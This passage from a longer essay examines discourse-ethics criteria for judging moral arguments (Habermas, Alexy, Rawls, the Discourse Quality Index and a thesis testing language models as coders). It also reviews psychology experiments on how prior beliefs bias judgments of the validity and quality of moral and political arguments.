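The rule about the origin of convictions would have been particularly useful to the judge of 1850. It requires the same kind of inquiry as McPherson's debunking indicator, and the judge could have followed it without first having doubts about slavery.

Alexy deliberately doesn't prescribe the convictions people start from. A theorist who laid down moral premises for everybody would have to defend them, and has no reason to think his own convictions generally better than the participants'. The rules also don't determine every step, so two people can follow all of them and reach contradictory norms. Alexy calls a norm discursively necessary if everyone supports it when the discussion stops, discursively impossible if everyone rejects it, and discursively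 possible if they still disagree. Each label depends on who took part, how well they followed the rules and when they stopped. Suppose ten planters agree that slavery is permissible. If an enslaved man then joins the discussion and isn't persuaded, the norm changes from discursively necessary to discursively possible, even though nobody has refuted an argument for it.

### Rawls's competent judges

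Few people who assess arguments can assemble everyone concerned. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, comes closer to their situation by setting conditions for the individual judge. He hoped to discover moral principles by studying the decisions of competent judges, so he couldn't define a competent judge as someone who held the right principles without making the method circular.

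For Rawls, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world. He looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider his opinion, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He also has "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict, which means he imagines what each interest means to the person who has it and gives it the care he would give his own.

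Rawls then counted only the judgements that such people make in good conditions:

- The judge has nothing to gain and no punishment to fear.
- The conflict is a real one.
- The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- He feels certain of his answer, and did not get it by consciously applying a moral principle.
- Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.

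A slaveholder fails at once, because he profits from the answer and has not heard from the people he owns. He couldn't pass by claiming that only white men are competent to judge. Rawls called it a mark of ideology to reserve moral knowledge for one race or class, because race and class have no known connection with gaining knowledge.

A Northern judge who owned nobody and listened carefully to people who had escaped from slavery would do much better. But if he concluded that slavery was wrong, he might fail the last condition. Rawls required agreement because he saw no reason to trust a judgement that competent people dispute. This requirement excludes both sides' judgements on a contested issue, but under a consensus it can exclude only the dissenter's, so the procedure can favour the prevailing view without mentioning it. Rawls's reference to "other times and places" gives some protection,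 since Britain had already abolished slavery in most of its empire. He also accepted that considered judgements can be mistaken. For example, people often blame somebody for a trait he could not have changed, and many take it back when reminded of the principle that one shouldn't.

### Scoring a speech with the Discourse Quality Index

In *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues turned Habermas's rules into the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring system for political speeches. A coder first checks that a speech contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or shouldn't decide, and then codes the speech in seven categories. The index leaves out sincerity because a coder can't see whether a politician means what he says.

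They tried the index on a House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. In one short speech, David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, supported taxing men and women separately. He said that abused women sometimes find it difficult to leave home and that separate taxation helps give them the courage.

| Category | Codes | Rendel's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation | 1 |
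| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more | 2, because he explains how the tax change would help |
| Content of justification | 0: group interests; 1: neutral; 2: the common good, either as the greatest good of the greatest number or as help for the least advantaged | 0, and possibly 2 as well if abused women count as least advantaged |
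| Respect for groups | 0: only negative statements; 1: no explicit statement either way; 2: at least one positive statement | Probably 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | The same three codes | Probably not applicable, since he agrees with the demand |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them | Probably not applicable, since he faces none |
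| Constructive politics | 0: keeps to a position; 1: suggests a compromise that belongs in another debate; 2: suggests one that fits this debate | 0 |

Steenbergen and colleagues report the codes for participation, level of justification, group interests and constructive politics. The others follow from their instructions, with some room for doubt. (A speech can get 0 and 2 together for content, because a speaker can appeal to a group and to the common good.)

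They calculated a total by adding the scores for level of justification and respect for groups, plus one point for any appeal to the common good. That gives Rendel 3 or 4 out of 6, close to the average of 3.98 for the debate's 56 relevant speeches. They left out respect for others' demands. In the nine speeches where all the relevant categories applied, speakers who scored well on the other categories tended to score badly on that one.

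Two of the index's designers, Marco Steenbergen and Jürg Steiner, independently coded the whole debate. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. This figure is slightly inflated, because every speech got the same code for participation, group interests and constructive politics. Without the 168 judgements in those categories, agreement falls to 87%. They agreed least often on level of justification, at 73%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for level of justification and 0.56 for counterarguments. Coders who hadn't designed the index might well agree less.

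Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook* that agreement also doesn't establish that the index measures good deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has produced no threshold score for high or low quality.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, so most studies cover a few thousand speeches at most. In *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Liu (2026) tested whether language models could do the coding. Liu and a trained collaborator independently coded 200 short contributions to Commons debates on public safety, and so did four models (two versions of Claude, one of Llama and one of Qwen). Each model turned the written instructions into evaluation steps, then gave a rationale and a score. It did this five times per contribution,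 and Liu took the median score for each model and then the median across models.

These agreement figures use Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa, so they aren't directly comparable with those for 1998.

| Category | Liu and the collaborator | The models and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

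Liu decided beforehand that the models could stand in for a human coder if their agreement came within 0.10 of the agreement between the humans, including the margin of error. They passed in all three categories, matching Liu's reading about as well as a trained colleague did. Neither the models nor the colleague matched it well on counterarguments, and Liu suspects the wording of the instructions more than the models.

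Liu's thesis covers only these three categories. It omits constructive politics because nearly everyone in an adversarial debate would score 0, and content of justification because theorists dispute whether an appeal to the common good should rank above an appeal to a group's interests. It also omits participation because the chair decides who speaks, so this version doesn't check who was allowed into the debate. That omission matters most when the people shut out are the ones who disagree.

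### Whether the rules are morally neutral

Liu's reason for dropping content of justification also applies more broadly. Giving the common good the highest code is a moral choice, even though the code names no policy, and critics say that discourse ethics as a whole rests on moral choices too. A man who believes that some people are born to rule will not accept that everyone should have an equal say, and (U) requires him to count the interests of people he thinks count for less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some feminist philosophers have a different worry, that a test of what everybody could accept leaves out the particular people and situations that often matter morally.

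Apel and Habermas reply that nobody can argue against the presuppositions without relying on them. They call the attempt a performative self-contradiction, because what the speaker says conflicts with what he takes for granted in saying it. For example, a slaveholder might try to prove to an enslaved man that the man is unfit to judge a proof. If the slaveholder is serious about convincing him, he is treating him as fit to judge.

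The slaveholder can avoid arguing with the enslaved man by defending slavery to his neighbours instead. Habermas would answer that the slaveholder claims slavery is right, not just that his neighbours like it, and that anyone who makes such a claim is obliged to defend it against all objections, including the enslaved man's. This seems to me the best part of the reply, but it doesn't apply to a slaveholder who claims only that slavery suits him. It also doesn't force anyone to argue with everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the necessity of arguing as weak, because it rests on the fact that people in modern societies can't give up argument completely. Planters could satisfy that need by arguing with one another, as they often did.

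A recent quarrel over Habermas shows the appeal and limits of the reply. An essay in The Point accuses the philosopher Raymond Geuss of bad faith for giving reasons against the power of reasoning. But it concedes that the accusation "only goes so far" as a rebuttal, and that one can consistently reject discussion, as Jacques Derrida did in 1981 when he brushed off Hans-Georg Gadamer's attempt at a dialogue.

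Suppose the reply does succeed. Habermas says that the presuppositions impose duties on people only while they argue, and that these duties are not moral ones. This is how he answers the charge that he assumed morality at the start. A slaveholder could then let an enslaved man speak for an hour, listen with an open mind, and send him back to the field. He would have to promise not to whip the man for what he said, and keep that promise, so the duties would still restrict his power. To reach a verdict on slavery itself, Habermas needs (U), which is much easier to reject. Ndayambaje (2017), in *What Goes Wrong in Habermas’s Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, disputes its derivation, and some philosophers who accept discourse ethics do without it.

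So the rules that are hardest to deny have little bearing on slavery. Alexy avoids this difficulty by admitting that some of his rules have moral content. He thinks this would be a fault only if practical reason had to be free of morality, if nobody could justify the rules, or if their content made them useless in practice. In his view, a full account of practical reason probably needs some moral content. This position is more candid, but a person who rejects equal consideration can fairly say that the rules were biased against his view from the start.

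### A debate without enslaved people

At a public meeting in 1850, white men might discuss slavery politely for five hours and vote to keep it. Habermas, Alexy and Rawls would all object that the people most affected never spoke, and they could do so without assuming that slavery was wrong. Given this objection, the meeting's agreement is no longer a reason to think slavery acceptable, and the judge of 1850 could no longer mark line 3 down on the grounds that everyone he respected had rejected it. But the objection doesn't show that line 3 is true.

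The organisers might answer that they had excluded nobody who could make a relevant contribution. But conditions on who may take part can do a lot of harm without mentioning any conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the coffee-house public Habermas wrote about was in theory open to any literate person, but nearly all its members were educated men with property. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. A literacy rule would have kept most enslaved people out of the meeting, and the organisers could have called it a rule about competence.

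The Discourse Quality Index would not have exposed the problem either. If nobody complained of being interrupted, every speech would get full marks for participation. Steenbergen and colleagues admit that the index doesn't account for people barred from a debate, and say that researchers should add this before using it outside parliaments. A planter at the meeting could argue that slavery guarantees labourers food for life, add that their cotton pays for roads that benefit the whole country, and praise them as loyal. He would get the maximum of 6: 3 for two complete justifications, 1 for the common good and 2 for respect. An abolitionist who gave only the four-line antislavery argument would get at most 5, because he offered one justification. Anyone who then proposed to ban slavery in some new territories and allow it in others would get the top code for constructive politics, and the abolitionist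 would get 0 for rejecting the compromise. Steenbergen and colleagues leave the question of whether high scores lead to just decisions to further research.

If enslaved people also took part in the discussion and were protected from reprisals, they would not accept slavery, so it would fail (U), even though (U) doesn't mention slavery. But the planters might not accept abolition, since they would lose most of their wealth, and then a ban on slavery would fail (U) as well. Habermas requires participants to take up one another's point of view and to be willing to revise how they describe themselves, and he would expect the planters to give way if they did this honestly. Alexy, however, thinks that people might still disagree after an ideal discussion of unlimited length, because nobody can know how real people would behave in one.

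A judge working alone could have partly approximated the fuller meeting. Alexy allows that one person can imagine a discussion and can learn a good deal from literature and everyday life about how others see their interests. The result is uncertain, but Alexy doesn't think that makes it useless. By 1850, for example, the judge could have read Frederick Douglass's 1845 account of his own enslavement.

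The rules seem less able to help when everyone admitted to the discussion shares an error. Suppose a meeting includes women as well as men, everyone speaks freely, and everyone sincerely agrees that women should not vote. Nobody has broken a rule of participation, but nobody raises the objection that would start the argument. Animals are worse off, because they can't take part at all and depend on people to raise objections for them.

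Alexy considers the objection that everyone can be mistaken. He answers that a norm is correct because it has survived the procedure, not because everyone agrees with it. He says the procedure works only if people can generally tell good reasons from bad. He compares this to a democratic constitution, which presupposes citizens capable of taking part in politics but can't create them by decree. This seems right, but a shared moral error may consist in everyone mistaking a bad reason for a good one. Under his rules, participants at least couldn't treat their agreement as final, since it holds only for them at that time, and someone who arrived later with a new argument could reopen the question.

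## Experiments on judging the logical validity of moral and political arguments

The judge of 1850 considered the antislavery argument valid, although he rejected its conclusion. Psychologists have tested whether real people can do this. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so calling a valid argument invalid is a mistake whatever moral theory one holds. Researchers can also keep the form and change the subject, and then any difference in people's answers must come from the subject. Validity is therefore the clearest test of whether someone can set a conclusion aside when judging an argument.

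Most of the experiments use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The researchers tell participants to assume that the premises are true and to say only whether the conclusion follows. If participants followed these instructions, their opinion of the conclusion would not affect their answers.

### Cigarettes and police dogs

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic short prose passages on topics such as smoking and police dogs. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to say whether a given conclusion followed. Without the surrounding prose, and slightly reworded, two of the arguments were:

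- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

Evans and colleagues used pairs of valid arguments with the same form but conclusions that differed in believability. In one argument, no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In the other, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Only the first conclusion is easy to believe. Evans and colleagues made invalid arguments by swapping the conclusions. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are, it doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette.

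They then ran two larger experiments to rule out other explanations. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed. In the third, students were told twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but they still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected nearly half of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. If the judge of 1850 had made errors as often as these students, he would have had only a slightly better than even chance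 of giving the antislavery argument full marks for logic, though its form is easier than those the students judged.

The students in Plymouth shared the beliefs at stake, such as the belief that cigarettes are addictive, which makes this the closest laboratory parallel to a prevailing consensus. Evans and colleagues could detect the influence of those beliefs without finding anyone who disagreed, because logic determined the right answers. No such check exists for whether line 3 of the antislavery argument is reasonable to believe. The parallel is also imperfect because the beliefs were factual and fairly weak. When another group of 32 people rated how believable the conclusions were, the unbelievable ones averaged only about one point below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and a slaveholder would have rated "slavery is wrong" lower than that.

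The students had nothing to gain from believing that cigarettes are addictive, so their errors are hard to attribute to motivated reasoning. A more plausible cause is selective scrutiny, in which people accept believable conclusions without checking and examine the logic only when a conclusion looks wrong. Evans and colleagues looked for this in recordings of students thinking aloud. Students mentioned the conclusion first and then a premise in 31% of the recordings for unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those for believable ones. The researchers thought this difference too small to explain the results. Even when students worked from the premises to the conclusion, they accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. People don't say everything they think, so the recordings may understate how unequally the students checked, but unequal checking is probably not the whole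 cause.

One problem with the design is that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. The students may have been reluctant to accept that no addictive things are cheap, despite the instruction to assume it. Several later researchers avoided this by putting a nonsense word in both premises, so that participants would have no opinion about whether either was true. One argument from 2023, for example, has the premises that all abortions are mibs and that all mibs are a personal choice.

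### Arguments that divide liberals and conservatives

*(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies that used political arguments instead of arguments about cigarettes. Half of the arguments had conclusions that liberals tend to believe, such as that abortion is not murder, and half had conclusions that conservatives tend to believe, such as that tax increases harm the economy. The paper uses "soundness" to mean validity.

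| Study | Participants | Political arguments each | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 924 visitors to the website YourMorals.org | 16 formal syllogisms | 73% |
| 2 | 1,489 visitors to the website Project Implicit, after logic training | 4 in everyday language | 53% |
| 3 | 1,109 liberals and conservatives in a nationally representative US sample | The same kind as in Study 2 | 56% |

In Study 1, the more conservative participants were, the more readily they accepted arguments with conservative conclusions compared with liberal ones. The odds ratio for this interaction was 1.49, where 1 would mean that ideology made no difference. Participants were far more likely to accept valid arguments than invalid ones, but liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting flawed arguments that supported the other side. The interaction between ideology and conclusion appeared again in both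 later studies, though it was about half as large in Study 3 as in Study 2. Gampa and colleagues call the effects modest but persistent.

In Study 3, participants also judged arguments about invented creatures and festivals. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on these, so neither group seems to be worse at logic in general.

The everyday-language arguments were harder than they look. One of those on abortion goes roughly like this:

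1. Judge Wilson believes that we have the right to end the life of any living thing that is not a person.
2. She believes that a fetus is a person.
3. She therefore concludes that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus.

This argument is invalid because her first belief covers only living things that are not persons. It leaves open whether we may ever end a person's life, for example in self-defence. The same mistake is easier to see in an argument about shopping. If a shop is closed, you can't buy milk there; this shop is open; therefore you can buy milk there. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the shop may have run out of milk.

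In conversation, though, people often say "if" when they mean "only if", and a listener who understood Judge Wilson that way would accept her conclusion. This may partly explain why participants in Study 2 scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't explain why their errors depended on their politics.

The pattern also appears in Sweden. Dolan (2022), in *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning*, describes a study by Julia Aspernäs, Arvid Erlandsson and Artur Nilsson of 1,005 Swedish adults, also a nationally representative sample. The topics included refugees, private health care, military defence and climate change. Some of the arguments had openly moral premises, such as that the state should equalise incomes if the labour market is unfair. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants both did worse when the correct answer went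 against their own side.

### Logic training and payment for accuracy

In Study 2, Gampa and colleagues found that participants still made ideological errors after being taught what "valid" means. Before the test, everyone was given four easy practice arguments and told the correct answer after each one. The study can't show whether this training reduced the errors, because it had no untrained group and used different arguments from Study 1.

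*"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a study by Vladimíra Čavojová, Jakub Šrol and Magdalena Adamus. The researchers asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly students, about their views on abortion and then gave them 36 syllogisms, some neutral and some with a conclusion for or against abortion. Participants had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own view and rejecting invalid arguments for it, and those who already knew some logic did no better. The effect was modest, and it seemed larger among people with more pro-life attitudes.

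The bias was also larger among participants with experience or training in logic. The researchers weren't sure why. One suggestion is that training had made people more confident in accepting arguments that suited them. These participants hadn't been assigned to study logic, so they may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as having stronger opinions. The result is a reason to doubt that a philosophy degree protects a judge from this bias, but it's weak evidence that the degree makes the bias worse.

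Another possibility is that participants knew the right answers but didn't care enough to give them. Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, tested this by paying for accuracy. They asked participants about their politics in one session and gave them the syllogisms at least several days later, so that people would be less likely to connect the two. In their first two studies, with 141 and 192 Americans, they found the usual ideological errors both without a bonus and with one. Their third study tested the effect of payment experimentally, offering some of the 439 participants 10 cents for each correct answer, which could roughly double their pay, and the others nothing extra.

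Participants with the bonus got an average of 16.3 of the 24 arguments right, compared with 15.8 for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the bonus had no detectable effect on the ideological errors either. It may still have had a small benefit, and a larger prize might have a larger one. But surveys suggest that payment reduces partisan cheerleading, in which people knowingly give a false answer to support their side. Keller and colleagues point out that it largely closed the gap between the parties in those surveys. The lack of a detectable effect here therefore suggests that most participants weren't just cheerleading.

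The table shows the percentage of arguments that participants at the two ends of the political scale accepted in this third study. (Keller and colleagues report accuracy, so the figures for invalid arguments are 100 minus theirs.)

| Argument | Very liberal (43 people) | Very conservative (39 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, liberal conclusion | 87 | 74 |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | 74 | 91 |
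| Invalid, liberal conclusion | 60 | 41 |
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | 48 | 60 |

Both groups accepted 60% of the invalid arguments for their own side, but they also accepted about three-quarters of the valid arguments for the other side.

### Moral beliefs that most participants shared

When opinions are this divided, a researcher can compare one side's answers with the other's. In their fourth study, Keller and colleagues tested 95 German students on arguments about the environment, but 85 of the students turned out to be environmentalists. That left too few opponents for a comparison, so Keller and colleagues compared how the environmentalists judged arguments with environmentalist and opposing conclusions. The effect appeared again, even though students received a bonus for each correct answer. In the whole sample, students accepted 52% of the invalid arguments with environmentalist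 conclusions and 35% of those with opposing conclusions. The difference was much smaller for valid arguments (92% and 89%).

*Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence* (Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra, 2025) used conclusions with more moral weight. Its 104 participants were mostly women, and their average age was 22. Half of the arguments on sexual violence had a conclusion that condemned it or supported women's interests, and half had a conclusion that excused it. One invalid argument was that everyone whose sexual pleasure is important is a cip, and all cips are women, so the sexual pleasure of all women is important. The premises imply that only women's sexual pleasure is important, but not that every woman's is.

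| Argument | Accepted when valid | Accepted when invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns violence or supports women | 95% | 73% |
| Excuses violence | 54% | 32% |
| Neutral, such as all brown mice being small | 93% | 73% |

Participants were about as lenient with arguments against sexual violence as with arguments about mice. They were much stricter with arguments excusing sexual violence, so they rejected nearly half of the valid ones. Most people would want such arguments to fail, but participants were asked only whether the conclusion followed.

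Aslanov and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that people's scores on a standard sexism questionnaire would explain their errors, but the scores did not. In an exploratory analysis, they found that participants' agreement with each conclusion did explain the errors. The more someone agreed, the more likely they were to call the argument valid. The researchers asked about agreement after the logic test, so accepting or rejecting an argument may have affected what some participants said they believed. This makes the study the weakest of the political and moral ones, although its results fit the others.

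### Ability and readiness

When people dislike an argument's conclusion, they may become worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Or they may tell them apart as well as ever but be less willing to call any argument with that conclusion valid. Psychologists can distinguish these two effects with signal detection analysis, which they also use to study memory and perception.

Suppose every argument gives a reader some impression of how strong its logic is. Valid arguments give a stronger impression on average than invalid ones, but the impressions vary, and some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The reader says "valid" whenever the impression is above a threshold. The reader's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones is the distance between the two averages, and a lower threshold makes the reader more ready to say "valid".

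If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, a researcher can calculate a reader's ability from the share of valid arguments the reader accepts (*H*) and the share of invalid arguments the reader accepts (*F*).

ability = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two readers with the same ability and different thresholds.

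| Reader | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Simple difference | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 31% | 7% | 24 points | −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Subtracting the percentages alone would make the lenient reader look better at logic. Psychologists used essentially this subtraction for decades. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, for example, acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments differed by 47 points when the conclusions were unbelievable and by 24 when they were believable. Many theorists concluded from such results that people reason better when they doubt the conclusion, and built their theories to explain why.

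In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that the theorists had been explaining an artefact. They asked participants how confident they were in each answer, to see how the acceptance rates change as the threshold moves. They concluded that believability changes only people's readiness to accept an argument. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen disputed this analysis the following year, partly because it pooled the answers of people who differed from one another. Pooling can mislead even when everyone has the same ability. For example, the strict and lenient readers together accept about 57% of valid and 28% of invalid arguments, which gives an ability of 0.76 under the formula, lower than either reader's.

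Trippas and colleagues therefore reanalysed 22 studies, with 993 participants, using a model that allows for differences between people and between arguments. Overall, they found that the believability of a conclusion made no difference to how well people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. This is the best evidence available on the question, and it supports the view that believability affects people's readiness to call an argument valid. The original experiment fits that view less well. If the students had only lowered their threshold for accepting arguments, they should still have accepted more valid than invalid ones, but they accepted 92% of both when the conclusion was believable. However, each of those percentages comes from only 24 answers.

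The political experiments also mostly fit the readiness account, although their titles refer to impaired reasoning. In the third study by Keller and colleagues, very liberal participants accepted valid arguments 13 percentage points more often when the conclusion was liberal, and invalid ones 12 points more often. Very conservative participants accepted valid arguments 17 points more often when the conclusion was conservative, and invalid ones 19 points more often. By the formula, both groups were slightly better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion favored their own side, but the groups were small enough that this could be chance. In the first study by Gampa and colleagues, ideology also affected judgments of valid and invalid arguments about equally.

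If this is right, a biased judge of logic is a little like an examiner who takes ten marks off every essay for one side. The examiner can still rank the essays on that side correctly, but can't fairly compare them with essays from the other side, as a debate judge has to do.

### Whether disliked arguments look less logical

Even if readers' ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones stays the same, a change in their readiness to call an argument valid has two possible explanations. They may demand more from an argument with an unbelievable conclusion, or the conclusion may make the argument look less logical, whether or not it is valid. Trippas and colleagues explain that the standard model cannot distinguish these, because raising the threshold for calling an argument valid has the same effect on the answers as lowering the average apparent strength of both valid and invalid arguments.

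Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to determine whether believable arguments look stronger or people demand more from arguments with unbelievable conclusions. They gave 40 students only believable conclusions and another 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments simply looked stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and both groups would have the same acceptance rates. Instead, the students with believable conclusions accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, compared with 75% and 34% for the others. Stephens and colleagues concluded that people do demand more from unbelievable conclusions, and a later version of their work is titled *Belief bias is response bias* (2019). But the inference assumes that students adjust their thresholds to the arguments they see.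 If students instead had a fixed idea of how strong a valid argument should look, they would give the same answers if believable arguments looked stronger.

Another way to study ability is to use a task in which a readiness to say "valid" doesn't help. In two experiments described in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms together and could choose only one as valid. The researchers found no belief bias.

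Beliefs may still impair people's ability to judge validity in some conditions. Trippas, Handley and Verde found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, the effect also depended on participants having high cognitive ability and unlimited time. The meta-analysis likewise suggests that beliefs affect some people's reasoning more than others'. One explanation is that only able and unhurried people get far enough into a difficult argument for their beliefs to change how they reason about it. The effect may therefore apply to philosophers and referees, who usually have the ability and the time, and who judge moral arguments that are seldom as simple as a syllogism.

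## Experiments on rating everyday moral and political arguments

A newspaper column against the death penalty might mention a wrongful execution, the cost of appeals and the right to life. These reasons don't make the conclusion certain, so the argument is logically invalid, as are the arguments in nearly all newspaper columns. Readers have to judge how well the reasons support the conclusion, and no rule of logic can settle that. Psychologists testing whether readers judge fairly must therefore first choose a standard of quality, and their results depend on that choice.

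### Good and bad arguments about American politics

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann ran three such experiments for *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, published in *Cognition* in 2025. They wrote arguments on both sides of ten political topics, including abortion, gun control and climate change. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, such as the fact that America's rate of gun homicide is 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. Bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

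Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that 49 Americans, most of them Democrats, first compared the good and bad arguments to be used in the first two experiments side by side, to check that the good ones seemed better. The check therefore works only if ordinary readers can recognise quality when they see two arguments together, and if Democrats can recognise it in conservative arguments too.

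In the first experiment, participants rated how true they thought each of eight claims was, and then rated the quality of arguments about those claims. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did.

Asking people for their opinions first might have suggested that those opinions should count in their ratings, so in the second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference, and the results matched those of the first experiment.

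The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used two kinds of bad argument. One relied on a well-known figure's endorsement, and the other was inconsistent, mixing evidence for its conclusion with evidence against it. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an inconsistent argument from a closely related study. The argument is that abortion should remain legal because abortions are safe, women who are refused them tend to have worse health, and abortion protects women's bodily autonomy. Before the point about autonomy, it also includes the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable.

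Participants rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones lower and appeals to authority lowest. For each topic, the left-wing and right-wing inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

This result answers the objection that people in the first two experiments may have marked down an argument because they rejected its premises. One good argument for legal abortion in the 2024 study says that an unborn child has the potential for life as we know it only once it can survive outside the womb. An opponent of abortion will probably think this is false and lower the mark, as the judge of 1850 did with line 3. The opponent would then be disagreeing with a premise, and might not be thinking about the conclusion.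 But when two texts contain the same sentences, a reader who rejects a sentence in one has to reject it in the other.

One defence of the participants' ratings remains. A supporter of legal abortion who thinks that bodily autonomy matters more than the risk of treating lives as disposable could say that the same mixed reasons support legal abortion better than they support a ban, and rate the two versions accordingly. But she would have to notice that the reasons conflict. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the inconsistent arguments didn't make much sense if read carefully, and that he was surprised people preferred them to the appeals to authority. Many participants probably had not read them carefully.

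### How large the effect of belief is

The figure of "three times" depends on which beliefs and which arguments a researcher compares. In the 2024 study, Deans-Browne and colleagues analysed 152 Americans' ratings of 75-word arguments. Each step up the seven-point belief scale raised the rating of a supporting argument by 0.30 points on a six-point scale and lowered the rating of an opposing argument by 0.35. The average size of these effects is 0.325 points. There are six steps from "extremely false" to "extremely true", so the largest possible effect of belief is 6 × 0.325 = 1.95 points.

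Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues made the same comparison with 112 Americans in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025). The last column of the table shows the effect of belief divided by the effect of quality.

| Comparison | Largest effect of belief | Effect of quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and authority-based arguments, 152 people | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
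| Good and inconsistent arguments, the same 152 people | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Good and inconsistent arguments, 112 people | 1.2 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

The ratio is smaller when the bad arguments are worse. It also compares people at opposite ends of the belief scale. In the 2024 study, two people one step from the midpoint on opposite sides would differ by only 0.65 points, less than either effect of quality. So a marker with mild opinions may do much better than the ratio suggests.

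The 2025 paper also notes that prior belief need not make a rating irrational, since on one Bayesian model of argument, both prior belief and quality should affect how good an argument seems. Whether this excuses the participants depends on what they were rating. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false. The odds that the claim is true should then become four times as high:

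new odds = old odds × 4

If evidence multiplies the odds of a conclusion by four, someone who was 80% confident goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 16 to 1, and should end up about 94% confident. Someone who was 20% confident should end up at 50%. If they agree that the evidence multiplies the odds by four, they can give it the same rating for support despite their different levels of confidence. The participants in the 2025 study had to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which weakens the Bayesian excuse. The excuse still has some force because people with different background beliefs may also disagree about whether the number should be four.

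The same study tested a possible cause, that reading an argument people agree with brings related facts to mind and so makes the argument seem better supported than it is. If so, people should falsely remember reading supporting statements that weren't in the argument. A surprise memory test didn't show this for all arguments. Belief seemed to influence memory only when the memory task was difficult.

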